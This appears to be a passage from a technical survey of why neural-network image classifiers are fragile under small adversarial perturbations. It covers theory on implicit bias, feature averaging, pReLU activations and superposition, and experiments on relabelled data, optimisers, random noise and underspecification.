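If the inner product of any two different inputs is at most $d/2$ in absolute value, some network with one neuron per example classifies the same data correctly and withstands every input perturbation of size up to $\sqrt d/8$. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular and $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the perturbation size this network withstands grows like $\sqrt d$, while a perturbation of bounded size is still enough to change the trained network's classification.

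The KKT conditions explain why one vector works everywhere. They make each neuron's weights a sum of training inputs. For neurons that raise the score, the sum adds inputs with label $1$ and subtracts inputs with label $-1$, and for neurons that lower the score, it does the opposite. Subtracting $\sum_i y_ix_i$ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every score-raising neuron and raises that of every score-lowering neuron. Some score-lowering neurons may be off at the start, but the conditions tie each bias to the same coefficients as the weights, so these neurons are only slightly below their threshold and a small part of $z$ switches them on. The large negative biases that protected the stable network violate these conditions.

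Since $z$ depends only on the training data, it works on every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach from those data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that changes made for one network often fool another, although their networks were deeper and the transfer was only partial.

The limit on the size of the data set is severe. For inputs the size of a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, it allows about 50,000 examples if all are exactly perpendicular. Random inputs overlap a little, which reduces the limit to about 40. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which only the examples whose score is exactly $1$ or $-1$ count towards the limit, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

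Their experiments went well beyond the limit, training on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, or about 32,000 at most. At least 92% of these points had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a change far shorter than $\sqrt d$ along one direction flipped all of them. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so these networks could only memorise, and the results concern training points, not new inputs.

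### New inputs from clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by studying clustered data. The $k$ clusters have nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, and can be much larger than $d$.

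They proved that every KKT network classifies new inputs accurately, however wide it is. Implicit bias helps here, because a very wide network could have fitted the same examples and failed on new ones. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips these networks' answers on nearly all new inputs. A different network with $k$ neurons is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

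A classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training example, much like the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, is also stable when the clusters are tight. So a method with no training can be more stable than a trained network on the same data.

The theorem also qualifies the laws about network size. Under those laws, a smooth fit to noisy data requires many parameters, but in the theorem's setting no amount of extra width leads gradient flow to the stable solution.

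### Feature averaging

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) attribute this fragility to what the neurons learn. They call the clusters subclasses, since several share a label, and scale the data so that the centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors. All distances are then $\sqrt d$ times smaller than in Frei and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose there are $K=100$ subclasses, 50 in each class. One classifier has a neuron for each class, pointing in the average direction of that class:

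$$F(x)=\max\Big(\sum_{k\in+}\mu_k\cdot x,\,0\Big)-\max\Big(\sum_{k\in-}\mu_k\cdot x,\,0\Big).$$

The other has a neuron for each subclass and raises its output to a power $p$:

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\in+}\max(\mu_k\cdot x,0)^p-\sum_{k\in-}\max(\mu_k\cdot x,0)^p .$$

At the centre of a positive subclass, one of the 100 products $\mu_k\cdot x$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so both classifiers give a score of 1. An attacker with a budget of $r$ can lower all 50 positive products by $r/10$ each and raise all 50 negative ones by the same amount. The positive sum in $F$ falls to $1-5r$ and the negative sum rises to $5r$. The two sums are equal at $r=0.1$, and any larger $r$ flips the answer.

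This attack hardly affects $F^{(3)}$. With $r=0.1$, each negative product rises to only 0.01, so their 50 cubes add up to 0.00005. The attacker does better by moving straight towards a single negative centre, but then has to go halfway, a distance of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$.

Learning the subclasses is not enough by itself. If the neurons point at single subclasses but have no biases and no power, small contributions still add up, as in the fragile network of Vardi and colleagues:

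| What the neurons learn | Distance at which the answer flips, $K=100$ |
|---|---|
| Class averages | 0.10 |
| Single subclasses, $p=1$ | 0.14 |
| Single subclasses, $p\ge2$ | 0.71 |

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) named the first pattern and proved that gradient descent produces it. In their two-layer ReLU network, every neuron that raises the score becomes close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and every neuron that lowers it becomes close to a multiple of the sum of the negative ones. The network then has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero accuracy under changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. This confirmed a conjecture by Min and Vidal for a network whose output weights stay fixed. The result also applies to ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, whereas the KKT theorems apply only in the limit of infinite training.

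The proof requires very small starting weights, on the order of at least $k^{10}$ dimensions, and at least about $k^7$ examples. For ten clusters, that could mean ten billion dimensions. The effect doesn't seem to require numbers this large, since Li and colleagues also observed it with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

They also looked for feature averaging in CIFAR-10. They took a pretrained image network, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained this new part to separate five of the classes from the other five. Its neurons lined up about equally with the average features of all the classes on their own side. The result supports feature averaging in the last layers of a deep network, but it doesn't test the earlier layers, which had already learned from ten labels.

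### Finer labels

The network may average subclasses because its labels do not separate them. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, labelling each subclass prevents the averaging. They train a network to predict which of the $k$ clusters an input belongs to, then add up the probabilities within each class to get a binary classification. Each neuron lines up with one cluster centre, and the classifier withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

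Finer labels alone do not guarantee this result. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss but adds to every neuron the sum of all the centres in that neuron's class. This network fails at about $\sqrt{d/k}$, like the network trained on two labels. Both networks have almost no loss, but the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the stable one. This bias therefore improves stability with $k$ labels, although it harms stability with two.

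Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard deep image classifier, from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on ten labels and others on the same images grouped into two classes, then tested both on the two-class task. The networks trained on ten labels were more accurate under attack on both datasets. Sanyal and colleagues had found the same advantage with the detailed classes of CIFAR-100.

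The improvement has limits. CIFAR-10 networks ordinarily train on ten labels, and the conventional network that Salvatore and colleagues examined still had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. If averaging explains the remaining fragility, the ten classes must contain useful subclasses, which somebody would have to identify and label.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal's remedy keeps the two labels and changes the neurons. In their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, a neuron with weights $w$ outputs

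$$\frac{\max(w\cdot x,0)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}} .$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a higher $p$ multiplies the ordinary output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w$, which shrinks the output more as the angle grows.

The extra factor changes how neurons move early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the neurons turn first and grow later. While a score-raising neuron turns, each positive centre on its active side pulls it with a strength proportional to $p\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. With $p=1$, all these centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With $p=3$, a centre at a cosine of 0.5 pulls 25 times as hard as one at 0.1, so the neuron tends to turn towards whichever centre is already closest.

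Min and Vidal tested this on ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions with 2,000 neurons. The ordinary ReLU network learned the two class averages, while the pReLU network with $p=3$ learned all ten subclass centres and was much more robust. They also trained networks with 500 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Robustness increased with $p$, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the pReLU network kept more distinct patterns within each class.

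In a third test, they used a pretrained network to extract features from the photographs in Caltech256, merged the 256 classes into ten arbitrary groups, and trained a pReLU network on the features. Accuracy and robustness again improved as $p$ grew. These tests compared pReLU networks with ordinary ReLU networks, so they don't show how pReLU would compare with a network trained to resist attacks.

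A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) gave a proof for the clustered model in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They consider a mixture of $K$ Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. They first show that no classifier can withstand input changes much longer than $\sqrt2/2$. Under changes of that length, any classifier fails on at least a share $\min(K_1,K_2)/K$ of inputs, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of clusters in the two classes. With 50 clusters in each class, that share is half.

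They then prove that gradient flow on a pReLU network with $p>2$ comes close to this limit when the clusters are tight, without adversarial examples in training. The proof uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. It also assumes that each neuron's starting weights are small and clearly favour one centre, and that each centre has at least one neuron favouring it. Random starting weights don't meet this condition in high dimensions, though the method still worked from random starts in their experiments.

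Min and Vidal compared classifiers on 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible robustness, while an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation, and a linear classifier were all fragile. Large starting weights can also leave a network fragile in directions along which the data barely vary.

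The fragile result therefore comes from combining an ordinary ReLU, labels that merge several clusters, and gradient descent. Changing either of the first two can lead training to a stable network, at least on these data. Averaging also depends on how much the features overlap. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Simsek et al. (2025) study a regression problem with $k$ hidden directions and prove that the averaging solution is a saddle point when the directions overlap little. It becomes a minimum, where gradient descent can settle, only above a certain overlap.

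### From clusters to photographs

The proofs rely on nearly perpendicular clusters, and it is not obvious that photographs contain them. For $k$ clusters, the theorem of Frei and colleagues requires the cosine between any two centres to be below about $1/(10k)$, which is 0.05 for two clusters and 0.005 for twenty. Raw images have only non-negative pixel values, so they point in roughly similar directions. Even two images of random static have a cosine of about 0.75. Subtracting the average image, as Min and Vidal do, removes much of this overlap, but the remaining differences between photographs need not be nearly perpendicular.

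The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Frei and colleagues allow clusters about as wide as the distance from the origin to their centres. With the constants in their assumption, even two such clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions, roughly nine times as many as a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has. If the clusters are very tight and exactly perpendicular, the same assumption allows about 300 of them in as many dimensions as the photograph has. The theorem guarantees the effect only within these limits, but the effect may well occur outside them, as it did in the experiments.

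Feature averaging also predicts how large the loss of robustness should be. In Min and Vidal's example, it shrinks the change in input that the network tolerates by a factor of $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the number of subclasses. The factor is about 7 for 100 subclasses, and a hundredfold loss would require 20,000 subclasses. Photographs may contain that many useful features, but nobody has counted them. For ten subclasses the factor is only 2.2, so averaging over a handful of visible categories cannot by itself explain a very large loss.

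The theorems also cover only two-layer networks trained directly on idealised data. They prove that gradient descent can select a fragile network when a stable one is available, but not that this is the main reason deep image classifiers are fragile, because a deep network learns its own features, and these could already be fragile before the last layers combine them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) moves closer to real data by working with approximate clusters in the internal features of pretrained networks.

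### Slow progress towards a stable solution

Gradient descent can head for the most robust network and still take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with two neurons and one input,

$$\Phi(x)=\max(w_1x+b_1,0)-\max(w_2x+b_2,0).$$

The training set has two points, $-1$ with label $-1$ and $1$ with label $1$. The best boundary is at zero, which gives both points an input margin of 1. Gradient flow and gradient descent both approach this boundary once both points are classified correctly. But for almost every initialization with a loss below 0.5, the distance to it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

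Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, so $x^*$ approaches zero only as the denominator grows. It grows very slowly because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. The score at the positive point, $u=w_1+b_1$, increases by $\eta e^{-u}$ with each step of size $\eta$, so $u$ and the denominator both grow like $\ln(\eta t)$.

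Suppose that $w_1$ starts at 2.5, $w_2$ at $-0.5$ and both biases at zero, with $\eta=0.05$. The numerator then tends to 1, and the denominator is about $\ln(\eta t)+1.5$. The boundary starts at exactly zero, drifts to about 0.17 after some 500 steps, and then begins to return:

| Distance from the best boundary | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 98,000 |
| 0.05 | about 2 billion |
| 0.02 | about $2\times10^{22}$ |
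| 0.01 | about $10^{44}$ |

At a billion steps a second, reaching a distance of 0.02 would take about 700,000 years. Such starting weights are not especially rare. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculate that the constant in the numerator has an absolute value of at least 1 in about a tenth of the runs that learn both points from standard random weights. In their simulation, 2,368 of 10,000 runs learned both points.

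Robustness falls only slightly in this example. The margin never drops below about 0.83 of the best possible value, and it returns to 0.9 after 98,000 steps. Slow convergence in such a problem therefore does not explain well why networks fail under invisible changes. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, since they can contain the same two-neuron system, but they do not prove how much margin a larger network would lose.

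Because of this slow rate, ordinary training may never approach the limit that the KKT theorems describe. In the two-point problem the loss falls like $1/(\eta t)$, so reaching a loss of $10^{-30}$ would take about $2\times10^{31}$ steps at $\eta=0.05$. Vardi and colleagues reached that loss in their experiments only by increasing the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations. The finite-time theorem on feature averaging is therefore better evidence about the networks engineers train in practice, despite its strong assumptions.

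For linear classifiers, some methods approach the best margin faster than gradient descent. With normalised gradient descent, which enlarges its steps as the loss falls, the distance to the best margin shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and with a method that repeatedly rescales the parameters, it shrinks exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network such large steps can overshoot and switch neurons off permanently, and that the faster methods may not share gradient descent's implicit bias. If they do share it, they would help only where that bias favours a stable network. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, where the bias favours a fragile network, they would reach that network sooner.

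## Experiments that change one ingredient of training at a time

The theorems show that the loss, the architecture and the optimiser can each cause instability on specially constructed data. To find out which of them matters for ordinary images, researchers change one part of training and try to keep the rest the same. They rarely succeed completely, because settings that suit one network often fail on another.

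### Training on relabelled images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed only the training data. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image imperceptibly until a conventionally trained classifier assigned it to that class, and saved the result with the target class as its label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat", so the whole new training set appears mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

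One version used random targets. The other gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify nearly every test image.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
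| Altered images, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations linked the altered images to their new labels, yet what the network learned from them also worked on unperturbed images. The same faint patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs and predict their labels. Several research groups discussed the result in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended it.

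Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, it is useful if $\mathbb E[y f(x)]>0$, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the perturbation set. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Empirical risk minimisation rewards every useful feature, so the network relies on both kinds, and an attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones.

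This is a version of the claim that the loss causes instability, and it adds evidence that Thesing and colleagues lacked, because nobody deliberately inserted these patterns.

A second experiment instead tried to filter non-robust features out of the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a somewhat robust network. They concluded that instability is also a property of the data set and not necessarily tied to the standard way of training.

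The filter works less well than that suggests. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, the network trained on filtered data had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. They then used the network trained on filtered data to build another filtered data set, and the resulting images resembled those produced with an ordinary network. Ordinary training had apparently found non-robust features again in the filtered data. Cleaning the data is a weak remedy if using any feature that predicts the label still lowers the loss, and this kind of cleaning requires an adversarially trained network.

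### Attacks that use no predictive feature

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that instability could have other causes. They cited Nakkiran, who made adversarial perturbations that fool one network but not others trained the same way from different random seeds. Crawford and colleagues reproduced these perturbations and trained new networks on the perturbed images and their target labels. The new networks' accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. In their replication with ordinary attacks, the figures were 62.0% and 33.4%. So some perturbations change a network's answer without containing anything that predicts labels.

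Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. For each network under attack, they trained four copies from different random seeds and recorded how far an attack moved the copies' average output. They divided this shift by the typical difference in output between normal images of the two classes involved. A value near 0 means that the attack works only on the network it targeted, and a value of 1 means that the copies also respond as they would to an image of the other class.

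They also compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. In the table, a successful attack counts as a bug if its value is below 0.05.

| Largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy, SGD | Bugs among successful attacks, SGD | Robust accuracy, SAM | Bugs among successful attacks, SAM |
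|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Bugs matter most for the smallest attacks. At 8/255 almost none are counted, but an attacker who looked for them might still find some, because gradient-based attacks seem to mostly change predictive features once the perturbations are large enough to do so.

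SAM removes many bugs but barely changes the features. The average change per pixel value needed to alter the predictive features was 0.013 with both SGD and SAM, but 0.051 after adversarial training. These results are fairly good evidence that the training procedure affects instability at very small radii. They are weaker evidence about the optimiser alone, because SAM also changes what training minimises.

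The measure counts any flaw that all the copies share as a feature of the data, even if training caused it. It would miscount the universal perturbation that Vardi and colleagues traced to gradient descent, which they observed even with random labels, where there is nothing to predict. Some of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues attribute to predictive features could therefore come from the implicit bias of training. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem by testing directly whether the perturbations predict labels on new images.

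### Comparison with human vision

Ilyas and colleagues describe instability as a human-centred phenomenon, because networks use any feature that predicts the label, including some that people happen not to see. If this were the only difference between networks and people, adversarial training should produce classifiers that rely on much the same features as people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers confidently assigned different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

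On pictures designed around a given classifier, its answer matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. An average near 50% was guaranteed for the classifiers, because the two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any person. The experiment could have found that one classifier was consistently closer to people than the others, but it did not.

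Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap suggests that classifiers can withstand small changes and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people. It does not measure instability, because these pictures are not small perturbations of photographs.

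### Features that share neurons

The relabelling experiments concern which patterns a network uses, while newer work studies how the network represents them. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works on normal inputs because few features are active at a time.

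If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. An attacker can change many of them slightly so that every change shifts the reading in the same direction.

If $n$ directions share $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps with any one direction, including 1 for its overlap with itself, add up to $n/m$. An attacker who spreads a fixed budget over all the features can then move the reading of feature $j$ $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far as one who changes only that feature. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2. A hundredfold effect in one layer would take 10,000 features per dimension, so superposition in a single layer probably cannot explain the extreme fragility of image classifiers. But the effect may compound across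 layers. Six layers like the one in this example would multiply it to 125 if every layer contributed fully.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the width $m$ of one layer in a network trained on an artificial task. Each class had its own group of input numbers, and the right answer was the class with the largest total. The network compressed the inputs into $m$ numbers, then computed a score for each of $k$ classes. When $m$ was smaller than $k$, the perturbations found by a standard gradient-based attack closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between the network's learned directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When $m$ equalled $k$, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempts changed its answer without also changing the right answer.

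Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random seeds on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Here the architecture causes the instability, and a wider layer removes it. This agrees with the general trend that von Berg and colleagues found, but does not involve the theorem about striped data.

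The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's effect on the ten classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions in that layer. The correlation was 0.89 with a layer of width 2 but only 0.16 with width 10. Attacks still succeeded at width 10, so these overlaps cannot be the main reason they succeeded there. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for instability but not necessary.

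Weight decay, a common remedy, penalises large weights. In their classifiers, stronger weight decay made the last layer use fewer effective dimensions. As the number of effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so a standard regulariser may increase interference. However, the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how small the attack can be.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer in the data led the networks to represent more features, and vulnerability generally rose, though it dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training instead led the networks to represent fewer features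 per dimension. In the one pair of networks they examined closely, it also roughly halved the average overlap between features.

They could test only the second direction on ResNet18, a real classifier, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The approximation was more accurate for networks trained against stronger attacks, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but an attack could activate extra features for other reasons.

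Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work with non-robust features by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop them, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space. Elimadi used the same kind of small network but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

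The match is perfect partly because the set-up makes it almost inevitable. The attacks had a tenth of the average input's length, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, and the network had little to gain from keeping it. Real non-robust features may not be so weak relative to the attack. The experiment makes Elimadi's explanation plausible, but it still needs to be tested in a real classifier.

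### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, or transformers, which divide the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer. Transformers were more robust in early comparisons, but they were often much larger than the convolutional networks and trained with a different recipe.

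Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, matched the two more closely by comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. After conventional training, both had about 77% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 0% robust accuracy at 4/255. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU, so the fixed-architecture theorem for ReLU networks doesn't apply to it, but it is just as unstable.

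A difference appeared after adversarial training, and a single component accounted for it:

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Attacks with small textured patches gave a similar result. The transformer withstood 47.7% of them and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but the transformer had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix too, it withstood 49.1%. The transformer's advantage on unusual images that had not been attacked did seem to come from its architecture.

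*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), summarizing earlier work, likewise reports that transformers are not inherently more robust to attack. The activation function seems to matter more than the architecture family, and Min and Vidal found the same in much smaller networks.

Model size and the amount of training data also matter, but their effects are hard to isolate. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data went with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and a model ten times larger with a 13.4% lower rate. The models also differed in their training objectives and in how carefully their images were selected, so these figures describe a trend across existing models, not the effect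 of changing size or data alone.

### Optimisers

Comparing optimisers fairly is difficult because each network tends to need its own. Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed when they replaced SGD with AdamW, an adaptive method that scales the step for each parameter separately. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy when they trained it with the recipe for convolutional networks, but that recipe also left out the strong data augmentation.

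In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the network, data and adversarial loss the same and changed the optimiser, testing Muon as well as SGD and AdamW. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it stretches all directions about equally, which limits how fast a layer's magnification can grow. The table gives their results for an 11-million-parameter convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained and attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. The results are from the point in training when robustness was highest. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

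| Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58% |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 56% |
| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 61% |

AdamW has the lowest robust accuracy but keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy under attack, so here it seems to have produced a worse classifier overall, not an especially fragile one. The ranking also depends on when training stops. By the end of training, SGD's robust accuracy had fallen to 41.73%, while Muon's was still 43.68% and its clean accuracy was also higher. On ImageNet, SGD did better than Muon.

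All these differences are much smaller than the effect of changing the loss. Conventional CIFAR-10 training leaves robust accuracy at or near zero for perturbations of up to 8/255, while adversarial training with any of the three optimisers raises it to around 40% or more. This supports the claim about the loss, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent as a cause, since all three optimisers follow gradients and may share much of the same implicit bias.

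### Random noise and chosen perturbations

The experiments so far rely on attacks that search for a damaging change. Testing with random noise would be simpler, but it misses most of the instability. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why with a single data point at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat decision boundary. A random change of length $\delta$ in $n$ dimensions moves the point towards or away from the boundary by only about $\delta/\sqrt n$, because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Noise therefore has to be roughly $\sqrt n$ times as long as the shortest attack before it often flips the answer. That is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. They prove that noise spread evenly over a ball of radius $\delta$ flips the answer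 with probability at most

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and $\delta=5\epsilon$, this is about $3\times10^{-28}$.

They checked this on networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair, a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then added random noise to each of those images 2,000 times. With noise up to five times as large as the attack's change to the image, at least one of the 2,000 attempts made the network misclassify 2.57% of the images. With noise up to ten times as large, the figure was 40.57%.

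Noise is poor at detecting instability, but it does far better than the theory predicts. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries with noise ten times the attack's length should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. Either real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack, which searched along a single gradient direction, often missed a shorter change.

A difference in margin explains the apparent conflict with the cube example of Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, where random noise of any size is enough. The margin is zero at the corners of the cube, so any noise is longer than the shortest attack.

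Sutton and colleagues study a less extreme case in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball of radius 1, with no gap between them. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, a typical point is about $1/\sqrt n$ from the dividing plane, and random noise of length $\delta$ moves it about $\delta/\sqrt n$ toward or away from the plane. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so as $n$ grows the chance that noise flips the classification approaches $\arctan(\delta)/\pi$ rather than zero. This limit is 3% for $\delta=0.1$ and 25% for $\delta=1$. With a fixed gap between the classes, however small, the chance falls exponentially with $n$. If the gap is narrow, an attack is still easy, but random testing almost never finds it.

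Adding noise to the training images is an equally poor remedy. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, even large random changes to the images during training barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, and accuracy fell sharply.

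## Experiments that repeat the same training run

In the cube example, two networks with equal loss and almost equal weights differ completely in stability. If the loss in ordinary training also fails to determine which network results, repeating a run with a new random seed should produce models that score the same but answer some inputs differently. Experiments on this retraining instability test whether the loss determines the network, without using attacks.

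### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the task. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so retraining would reproduce the fault, whereas the faults of an underspecified procedure differ from run to run.

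D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They tested the models on heavily corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
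| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A model's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two models typically disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. But the models also make far more errors on ObjectNet, and the disagreement rate is about two thirds of the error rate on both datasets. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is therefore better evidence of underspecification.

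Pixelation lowers performance by 56 points on average, while the runs typically differ from one another by only a few points. The training loss does not determine exactly how well a network handles pixelated images, but every network handles them badly. The large drop must come from something all the runs share, such as the data, the architecture or the implicit bias of training.

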